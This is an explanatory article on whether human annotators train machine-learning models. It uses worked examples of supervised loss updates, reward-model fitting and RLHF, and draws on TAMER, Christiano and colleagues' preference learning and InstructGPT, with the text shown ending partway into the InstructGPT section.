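# Human labelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback: do annotators train the model?

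## What training and labelling mean

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgements to examples for a machine-learning algorithm to use. An annotator may mark a photograph "cat", write a good answer to a question, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method that uses such judgements. People compare outputs of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and an algorithm then changes the model so that it produces more of what they preferred.

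In everyday speech, all of these people "train" the AI. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes a single workforce that labels colours, objects in photographs and the adequacy of chatbot replies. A 2024 article in the Indian newspaper DT Next says "Yesterday's photo tagger is today's essay writer", and uses "trainers" both for people who write texts for a chatbot to learn from and for people who rate its responses. Employers' job titles are just as loose, ranging from "AI annotator" to "LLM trainer" in the University of San Diego's careers guide *What Is an AI Trainer?*

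An annotator who labels a photograph "cat" or prefers answer B to answer A records a judgement. A program, not the annotator, later changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Whether the annotator has trained the model depends on what "train" means and on how the program uses the judgement.

### Models, losses and rewards

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a very small model might estimate a tree's age in years by multiplying the width of its trunk in centimetres by a single parameter, *w*. If *w* is 2 and the trunk is 50 centimetres wide, the model estimates that the tree is 100 years old. An annotator who has counted the rings records the age as 150 years, and that figure is the label.

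The loss measures how far a prediction is from its label. It is commonly calculated by squaring the difference, which here gives 50², or 2,500. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter rises. Here it is −5,000, and the minus sign means that a slightly larger *w* would give a smaller loss. An optimiser is the procedure that uses the gradient to update the parameter. The simplest, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.0001, *w* goes from 2 to 2.5, the estimate rises to 125 years and the loss falls to 625. A second update brings *w* to 2.75. The annotator supplied the label of 150, and an engineer chose the squared difference, the learning rate and the assumption that age is proportional to width. The optimiser calculated the new values of *w*.

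Neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots, follow the same outline with far more parameters. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes their training as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples and compares each with its label. In the backward pass, it adjusts the weights (the parameters that set the strength of connections in the network) to reduce the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether to raise or lower each weight.

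Many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no single correct output to measure a distance from. For these tasks, developers can use a reward, a number that grades the model's output, with higher meaning better. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a chooser of outputs, and write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that it produces output *y* when given the prompt *x*. Reinforcement learning is the family of algorithms that collect rewards for a policy's outputs and change its parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. Unlike the label in the tree example, which specifies a particular answer, a reward only grades the answer the policy gave and doesn't provide a better one to copy.

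### Three senses of "training"

To an engineer, training means *fitting*, which is adjusting a model's parameters with an algorithm so that a loss falls or a reward rises. Google defines it as the process of determining a model's ideal parameters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also include repeated adjustment of the weights in their definition. *Machine learning (ML)*, an explainer from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs and calls the algorithm "the method used to train this model". The person who counted the tree rings did no training in this narrow sense of fitting.

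Teachers and animal trainers train in an older sense, which one can call *shaping*. They use instruction or reward to bring a learner to behave in a certain way, and the learning itself happens in the learner's brain. Researchers have applied this idea directly to machines. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system called TAMER, in which a human trainer watches a software agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. They took the word "shaping" from B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning, where it means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour. They also discuss earlier work in which other researchers tried clicker training, an animal-training technique, on robotic and simulated dogs. Knox and Stone left out any reward from the environment so that the trainer alone defined which policy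 was best.

TAMER nevertheless fits a model, which predicts the trainer's approval. Whenever the trainer gives a signal, the program subtracts the signal it had predicted and uses the error to update the model. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer can "directly label behavior", which turns modelling approval into supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. TAMER's trainer, who works much like a dog trainer, is therefore also an annotator.

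The loosest sense is *supplying*, which means providing material that somebody else's algorithm uses. IBM's *What is data labeling?* places labelling in the preprocessing stage of development, before the model is fitted. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines data annotation as attaching descriptive information to data "without any change to that data". Under both accounts, data can be labelled before a model exists. ISO/IEC also caution that "ground truth", the standard term for the value on a labelled item, does not imply agreement with the real world. The value often depends on a rule that someone else wrote. For example, one puzzle that Privacy International report from annotators' unpaid courses is whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt.

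Annotators may do more than supply data. They never touch a model's parameters, but a dog trainer also shapes a dog's behaviour without touching its neurons. Unlike some annotators, though, a dog trainer sees how the learner behaves. The trainer in TAMER also sees each of the agent's actions, and Knox and Stone conjecture that such a trainer raises the standard as the agent improves. Someone tagging photographs sees none of the model's behaviour. Some annotators in Kenya did not know what they were labelling data for, according to a 2023 investigation by The Verge that Privacy International cites. Someone who compares two chatbot answers does see behaviour, which makes the job look more like an animal trainer's, although the judgement goes into a dataset and not straight back to the model. Other jobs fit neither description well. In Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI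 models that might replace them*, a journalist who spent six months correcting transcriptions and awkward phrasing for xAI's chatbot Grok called part of the work "being an editor of a robot".

### The order of training stages

Developers train a language model in stages, and annotators contribute to only some of them. The model begins with random parameters, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the optimiser adjusts these parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The text already contains the right continuation, so nobody has to label it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

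The result is a base model, which contains a good deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion parameters. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to Jeb Bush, John McCain and an executive order about faith-based organisations. It was completing a document of the kind found on the internet. After the later stages of training, a model treats the same words as a question and answers it.

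Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It uses the same kind of loss, but the text now consists of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as eliciting and formatting abilities that the model mostly has already. Preference training follows, using judgements that one output is better than another. RLHF is its best-known form. In the last stage, reinforcement learning continues with automatic rewards. A program checks whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests, and no person judges the individual output.

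| Stage | What the optimiser works towards | What annotators produce |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next piece of text | No labels |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproducing given answers | Demonstrations |
| Preference training | Outputs that people would prefer | Comparisons, rankings or ratings |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards | Outputs that pass a program's check | No judgements of individual outputs |

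People may still be involved where the right-hand column is empty. Bengio and colleagues describe data workers collecting, cleaning and curating text before pretraining starts. An automatic check often needs a reference answer, which a person may have written. Bengio and colleagues call the stages after pretraining "highly labour-intensive", but note that artificially generated data is reducing the labour.

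The sequence also varies more than a table suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that developers often skip preference training when they want a model for reasoning or for agent work, meaning tasks that the model carries out over many steps. Instead, they go directly from supervised fine-tuning to automatic rewards. A model trained this way may have learnt from human demonstrations without any annotator comparing two of its answers, in which case it would be false in every sense to say that raters trained it.

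### Two uses of a label

RLHF starts with labelling, although discussions of the subject tend to treat the two as separate. "B is better than A" is a label on a pair of texts, just as "cat" is a label on a photograph. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system in which developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimise a policy against it. The reward model is a second model, trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the process slightly differently, into ranking, aggregating the rankings, building the reward model and fine-tuning. In both accounts, the annotators' part ends after the first step.

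When a model learns to recognise cats, the label is the target, and the optimiser moves the model's output towards it. In RLHF, the annotator's comparison is a target only for the reward model. The reward model then scores outputs that the language model has just produced, which usually no annotator has read, and the language model is trained on those scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the purpose of this arrangement as minimising the need for direct human input.

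In symbols, the reinforcement-learning step looks for parameters θ that maximise the average reward,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where the prompts *x* come from a dataset *D*, the outputs *y* come from the policy itself, and *r* is the reward. People appear nowhere in this expression except through *r*. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses one such objective for both RLHF and automatic rewards. In RLHF, *r* is a neural network trained on human-annotated pairs; with automatic rewards it is a rule that compares the output with a reference answer. The optimiser needs a number and works the same way wherever the number originated.

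Reinforcement learning and annotators' comparisons can therefore each be used without the other. Coyne points out that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, fits the language model to human preferences without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning step. Any account of what annotators contribute has to distinguish the labels from the algorithm that uses them.

An account of who trains the model also has to include the people who write the annotators' instructions. Coyne distinguishes several roles that annotators' judgements might have. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule them freely. They may provide independent evidence, for instance about whether an output is true or whether the public would find it offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own as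 representatives of the population. Developers seldom state which they intend. The choice affects whether annotators can be called teachers, since an annotator who is guessing what the company would say is closer to a teaching assistant marking from somebody else's answer key.

The discussion below addresses two questions. The first is whether labelling photographs and comparing chatbot answers are training in the same sense. The second is how much of what a finished model has learnt came from the annotators and how much from the optimisation algorithm. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, a dog trainer's clicks carry very little information, but the trainer still clearly trained the dog. A textbook's author, meanwhile, may supply most of what a student knows about a subject without having trained or even met the student.

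## How a human label changes a model in supervised learning

The label in the tree example was a number, and the loss was a squared difference. Annotators more often choose a category, such as "cat", and categories have no natural order. *Softmax Regression*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows what would happen if an engineer numbered ten kinds of clothing from 1 to 10. With squared error, confusing a T-shirt (number 1) with trousers (number 2) would give a loss of 1, but confusing it with an ankle boot (number 10) would give a loss of 81. Classifiers therefore predict a separate probability for each category.

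### One label, step by step

Suppose an annotator looks at a photograph and picks "cat" from the options cat, dog and fox. The classifier takes the same photograph as input and calculates a score for each option, say 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. A function called softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities *p* that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The result is about 0.245 for cat, 0.665 for dog and 0.090 for fox, so the model's best guess is wrong.

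The program stores the annotator's choice as a target of 1 for cat and 0 for the other two. The usual loss for categories, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled category. Here it is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. It would be zero if the model gave "cat" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient of this loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 subtracts that difference from the score.

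| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient (probability − target) | −0.755 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| New score | 1.755 | 1.335 | −0.090 |
| New probability | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.087 |

After one step, "cat" is the best guess and the loss has fallen to 0.60.

The annotator contributes only the position of the 1 in the table's target row. If the annotator had picked "fox", the gradient would have been (0.245, 0.665, −0.910), and the fox score would have risen while the other two fell. The label determines which scores rise and which fall, but the size of the changes also depends on what the model already predicts. If the model had given "cat" a probability of 0.99, the label "cat" would have raised the cat score by only 0.01.

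Even the direction of the change depends partly on the engineer's choice of loss. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) notes that classifiers can also use the squared difference between probabilities and targets. With that loss, the gradient in the example would be (−0.500, 0.531, −0.032). The label "cat" would then slightly raise the score for fox, because squared error is lower when the leftover probability is spread more evenly.

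### Effects on parameters and other images

An optimiser can change the scores only by changing the parameters from which the model calculates them. The model uses the same parameters to score every other image.

Suppose a small model describes each photograph by two features and calculates each score as a weighted sum of them. The labelled photograph has features of 0.8 and 0.6. The gradient for a weight is the gradient for the score multiplied by the feature, so the two cat weights rise by 0.604 and 0.453. Together they raise this photograph's cat score by 0.755, as before. For a second photograph, with features of 0.6 and 0.8, the cat score rises by 0.725. For one with features of 0.6 and −0.8 it doesn't change, and for one with −0.8 and −0.6 it falls by 0.755. A single label has made the model more likely to call one unseen photograph a cat and less likely to call another one a cat. The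 annotator didn't control either effect, because both depended on how the model represents photographs.

Ren derives a general version of this for neural networks. Suppose the optimiser takes one small step on an example *u* with label *y*. The model's log-probabilities for another example *o* then change by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta \, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u,y),$$

where η is the learning rate. *G* is the gradient on the scores, which for cross-entropy is the prediction minus the target. *K* measures how similar the two examples are to the model, judging by how their scores respond to changes in each parameter. *A* takes account of the model's current prediction for *o* and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The label appears only in *G*.

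In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one training step on a correctly labelled image of a 4 had almost no effect on an image of a 0, but it also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, making the model more likely to misread the 9. Further training on labelled images of 9s has to undo that effect.

### Written demonstrations as labels

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same update to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That vocabulary has about 32,000 entries in the LLaMa models that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, use as an example. A demonstration is therefore a series of labels, each of which picks one token out of thousands. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration with tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>, the loss is

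$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before position *t*. These earlier tokens come from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and an annotator writes "It is Canberra". If each word is one token and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61, or about 2.53. A step of size 1 on the scores would raise the three tokens' scores by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The score for "Canberra" rises most, but the score for "It" also rises substantially, although "The capital is Canberra" would have been just as good an answer. The loss does not distinguish the fact from the phrasing. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) sets out how these effects add up across the tokens of an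 answer. A long demonstration can therefore teach the model a good deal about style that the annotator never thought about.

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a model can learn to imitate good summaries even if nobody has defined what a good summary is. People who write demonstrations contribute much more than a labeller who chooses among three animals, because they write the target output themselves.

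The optimiser would make the same update if the words in a demonstration had come from a web page, as pretraining text often does. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, counts pretraining as supervised learning too, with the next token as the label. Unlike a web page's author, the writer of a demonstration chose the words as a good response to a particular prompt.

### Fitting meaningless labels

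If the optimiser works the same way wherever labels come from, it should also work on meaningless labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with categories drawn at random. They trained the same networks with the same optimiser settings on the true labels and on the random ones, then tested them on 10,000 other images, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

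| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Multilayer perceptron | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Both networks reproduced 50,000 random labels without a mistake, and fitting them took only somewhat longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on new images. But a network called AlexNet failed to learn CIFAR-10's random labels when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

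Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples, each described by *d* numbers. That comes to 102,352 parameters for their version of CIFAR-10, while the small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

The ability to fit labels therefore comes from the network and the optimiser, not from the annotators' understanding of cats. But what the network learns does depend on the labels. Replacing random labels with true ones raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images by 76 percentage points, with everything else unchanged. Correct labels were necessary for good performance, but the annotators can't be credited with the whole gain, because the engineers' choice of network also made a large difference. The perceptron had slightly more parameters than the Inception network and fitted the same true labels perfectly,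 but scored 33 points lower on new images. Inception networks scan an image with small filters that they reuse at every position, and a perceptron has no such structure.

Many different functions fit the same training labels perfectly but disagree about new images, so something other than the labels must select one of them. In simple linear models, gradient descent provably selects the solution with the smallest parameters, measured by the square root of their summed squares. A popular explanation for the success of deep networks extends this idea, proposing that training favours simple functions, which then generalise well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with its accuracy on new data. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case that fits the explanation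 poorly. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits for a simple model, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, yet the error fell by half. Annotators don't control which function the optimiser selects, and researchers still can't fully explain why it is so often a good one.

### Right answers from wrong labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks do not learn everything by rote, although results with random labels might suggest that they do. They trained a network 100 times from different starting points, for one pass through the data each time. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones follow patterns common to many images. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples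 were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise individual examples later.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed this order directly. They trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them answers in which every digit was wrong. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct answer for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It started to reproduce the wrong labels only after step 5,000, and by the end it had memorised almost all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

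Ren's formula helps to explain why. An example's own label influences the model's prediction for it, but so do updates on similar examples. Ren tracked predictions in a toy problem with three categories and found that the prediction for a mislabelled example moved first towards its true category, then towards the wrong label. Early in training, updates on similar, correctly labelled examples had outweighed the example's own label.

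Networks do not always generalise before they memorise. Du and colleagues point to cases in which networks memorise first and generalise much later, and they expect generalisation to collapse if enough of the labels are wrong. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models can recover an arithmetic rule internally with about 80% of the labels wrong, although fitting the wrong labels keeps the rule from showing in their answers.

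Engineers can also limit how closely a model fits its labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a penalty on memorisation with a version of ImageNet in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The penalty reduced the network's fit to the wrong labels, while its accuracy on the intact labels stayed high. As a result, the network classified the images more accurately even though it matched fewer of the labels it was given.

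Some learning doesn't depend on the meaning of labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on randomly labelled photographs and then on different photographs. In some set-ups, the networks learned faster in the second round than they would have from scratch. The first layer's parameters had come to reflect the main patterns of variation in the images. With other settings, the first round slowed the second because later layers had become too specialised. When the first round did help, the benefit could not have come from the annotators, because the labels contained no information about the images.

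### Human choices around the label

Besides labelling images, people influence a classifier by choosing its categories. If the only categories are cat, dog and fox, an annotator has to label a wolf as one of them, and softmax has to divide the full probability among the three. The standard set-up also assumes that every image belongs to exactly one category. Because the designer made that assumption, the label "cat" lowered the dog score by 0.665 in the worked example, even though the annotator had not ruled out a dog in the picture. For images that may contain several things, Dive into Deep Learning recommends a separate yes-or-no prediction for each tag, which lets an annotator mark both animals.

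The choice of examples also affects what a model learns. If every fox in the collection stands in snow, a model that detects snow fits the fox labels as well as one that detects foxes, however accurate the annotators are. Engineers can also add examples without more work from annotators. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet training with and without altered copies of the images, such as cropped versions or ones with different brightness. With the other safeguards against memorisation switched off, the copies raised accuracy on new images from 59.80% to 72.95%. Each copy kept the original's label, so the engineers were in effect making their own judgement, across the whole collection, that these changes don't alter what an image shows.

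Written guidelines also affect many labels at once. Privacy International reported the puzzle of whether a shirt's reflection counts as a shirt, and a rule that settles it affects the label for every photograph with a reflected shirt. A rule that changes many labels probably influences the model more than the same number of careless mistakes would. The wrong sums in Du and colleagues' experiment shared no pattern, so the model learnt correct addition first and had to memorise the errors one by one. When annotators all follow the same questionable rule, their labels share a pattern, which the model can learn as readily as any other.

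Finally, when annotators disagree, an engineer has to choose how to combine their labels, and that choice can determine whether a training step raises or lowers a class's score. Suppose that two of five annotators call the photograph in the worked example a cat and three call it a dog. A majority vote gives the target (0, 1, 0) and a gradient of (0.245, −0.335, 0.090), so the training step lowers the cat score. The engineer could instead use the proportions as the target, (0.4, 0.6, 0). Cross-entropy works with such targets, and the gradient is still the prediction minus the target, here (−0.155, 0.065, 0.090). This raises the cat score, because the model had given "cat" a probability of only 0.245 and two fifths of the annotators chose it. Repeated training on the proportions moves the model towards assigning "cat" a probability of 40%, whereas training on the majority vote moves it towards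 certainty that the animal is a dog.

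## How human comparisons change a model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a condolence letter to a colleague. Many people would struggle to write a good one but can easily tell which of two letters they would rather receive. RLHF relies on this difference, so the language model writes several letters and annotators only have to compare them.

### Fitting the reward model

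A reward model takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and calculates a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would otherwise produce token probabilities. Annotators don't supply such numbers, only choices between outputs, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

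$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will choose each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

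The optimiser adjusts the reward model's parameters φ to reduce the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the output the annotator preferred and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other one. Say the reward model gives letter A a score of 0 and letter B a score of 1. It therefore predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will choose B. The annotator chooses A, which makes the loss −ln 0.27, or 1.31. A step of size 1 on the scores raises A to 0.73 and lowers B to 0.27, and the model now predicts a 61% preference for A. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been only 0.31, and each score would have moved by 0.27 in the opposite direction.

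This is the same calculation as in the cat, dog and fox example, but with two options instead of three. Softmax applied to two scores gives the same result as the Bradley–Terry formula, and the gradient is still the prediction minus the target. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe this step as supervised learning.

The labels are relative, however. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct. The loss also doesn't account for how strongly the annotator preferred it. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before fitting the reward model, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label. Engineers also decide how to treat ties. Christiano and colleagues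 gave tied outputs a target of one half each. They also assumed that annotators would answer at random 10% of the time, so the model could not predict a person's choice with certainty, however large the gap in scores.

### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model exists, the language model becomes the policy, and the optimiser looks for parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

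The program draws a prompt from the dataset *D*, and the policy writes a new output, letter C. The reward model scores letter C, and the program compares that score with the predicted score for the prompt. If the predicted score is 0.5 and letter C scores 1.1, the optimiser makes the words of letter C more probable. If letter C scores 0.1, it makes them less probable. Nobody needs to read letter C for this update to happen, and it would be the same even if a reader disagreed with the score.

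The annotator's choice between A and B influences this update because the reward model uses the same parameters to score all three letters. In the photograph example, one label changed the cat score for other images according to their similarity to the labelled one in the model's representation. In the same way, a preference for letter A raises the score of letter C if the reward model represents the two as similar. They might be similar in warmth, in length or in a phrase in the first line. The annotator may have had only one of these in mind, and the label doesn't record which. The comparison therefore affects the language model only through the reward model's extrapolation to text that nobody rated.

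Extrapolation becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs grow less like the ones people compared. The second term in the objective, the KL penalty, is meant to limit this. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm measures how much more probable an output has become since then, and its average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty's strength, β, sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given increase in probability. With β at 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets making an output e⁵⁰ times as probable, which in a letter of 100 tokens amounts to raising the probability of each token by about 65%. The objective has an exact solution, which is the basis of direct preference optimisation.

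Developers choose β, the prompts and the reference model, so two companies could train the same reward model on the same comparisons and still end up with different chatbots.

### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Textbooks on reinforcement learning call a label such as "cat" instructive feedback, because it gives the right answer regardless of what the learner did. A reward is evaluative feedback, because it only rates what the learner did. The policy can find a letter that scores higher than letter C only by writing it. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on exploration, and language models explore by choosing their words partly at random.

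In 1973, the engineers Widrow, Gupta and Maitra called learning from evaluative feedback "learning with a critic", as opposed to "learning with a teacher". The two were already easy to confuse. In the early 1960s, researchers had described neural networks in terms of reward and punishment, although the networks learned from labelled examples.

A comparison in RLHF gives the reward model instructive feedback and later contributes to evaluative feedback for the language model. The reward model is trained to predict which of two letters the annotator preferred, so if the annotator chose A, "A" is the correct answer. The reward model then grades a different letter. The annotator's judgement helps to shape that grade, which is used to train the language model. In the 1973 terms, the annotator is the reward model's teacher, and the reward model is the language model's critic. An annotator who writes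 a demonstration instead teaches the language model directly.

### Rewarding a learner live

TAMER, which learns from a trainer's live approval and disapproval, is the closest of these methods to training an animal. In Knox and Stone's main experiment, nine people watched a program play the puzzle game Tetris and pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone's instructions to them began, "In this experiment you will train a learning agent to play Tetris". At least a quarter of the participants couldn't program.

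The human trainers got their agents to a decent standard very quickly, but it was far below what an algorithm could reach with enough practice. By their third game, the agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. In earlier research, a genetic algorithm, which searches for good strategies without human feedback, had shown no progress in its first 500 games but cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

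Like dog trainers, the participants had to time their rewards correctly. In a second task, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast to judge each action separately. The program treated each key press as feedback on what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier and divided the credit among the actions in that period.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied the method to the Atari game Bowling using a deep neural network. After 15 minutes of live feedback, the agent played better than humans and often beat its trainer. The trainers needed only to recognise good bowling, so their own skill did not limit the agent's. Training without human judgements also helped. Before the sessions began, an optimiser had set 76,035 of the network's parameters by training the network to compress and reconstruct images of the game.

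Like Knox and Stone, Warnell and colleagues treat the agent's learning problem as supervised learning. TAMER's resemblance to animal training therefore comes from how the trainer and learner interact rather than from the optimiser. The trainer watches the learner, responds to what it does and sees its behaviour change within minutes.

In TAMER, the agent acts directly on the approval it predicts from the trainer, so there is no separate policy to train, unlike in RLHF. The trainer is supposed to have already considered the long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't plan for later rewards.

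### The simulated backflip

Live feedback requires somebody to watch, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that needed thousands of hours of practice. They ran three processes at the same time, so the agent could keep practising while the people were away. The agent learned from rewards predicted by a reward model, a program showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and an optimiser kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this independence from constant supervision as a defining feature of RLHF and excludes methods that need a person continuously present.

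In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them. The researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and nobody demonstrated a backflip or wrote a formula for one.

People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. In the Atari experiments, for example, contractors made 5,500 comparisons between clips of 25 steps each. Even if no clip appeared twice, they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million for which the agent practised. The reward model graded the rest. Christiano's method and Deep TAMER, developed by Warnell and colleagues, both took modest amounts of human time, but Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano's needed about 10 million steps of simulated practice during the interaction with people, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand.

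To find out how good the human labels were, the researchers also generated perfectly consistent comparisons from each game's score. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of computed ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of computed ones 40% smaller. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained with human labels did better than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learned from the game's own score. Overtaking by random exploration is difficult, and the annotators tended to favour clips in which the car was making progress towards passing another, which is a form of shaping in Skinner's sense.

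Some of the effect of human comparisons comes from the instructions researchers give the annotators. On a task with a four-legged robot, training on human comparisons worked clearly better than training on computed ones, apparently because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. For the Atari games, the researchers told contractors that they would be "trying to teach an AI", asked them to play each game for five minutes first, and listed what counted as good and bad play.

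The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the clips came from an unskilled player and gave the reward model little information about skilled play, so it captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people correct behaviour that their earlier choices had helped to produce, as an animal trainer does. But the contractors judged isolated clips and were told to ignore how the agent had got into the situation, so they were not following its progress as TAMER's trainers were.

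### InstructGPT

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues called their work preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came into use only afterwards. The method became widely known through language models, especially InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

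| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors did | Model that the optimiser changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Wrote demonstrations | Language model |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 | Ranked 4 to 9 outputs per prompt | Reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing | Language model |

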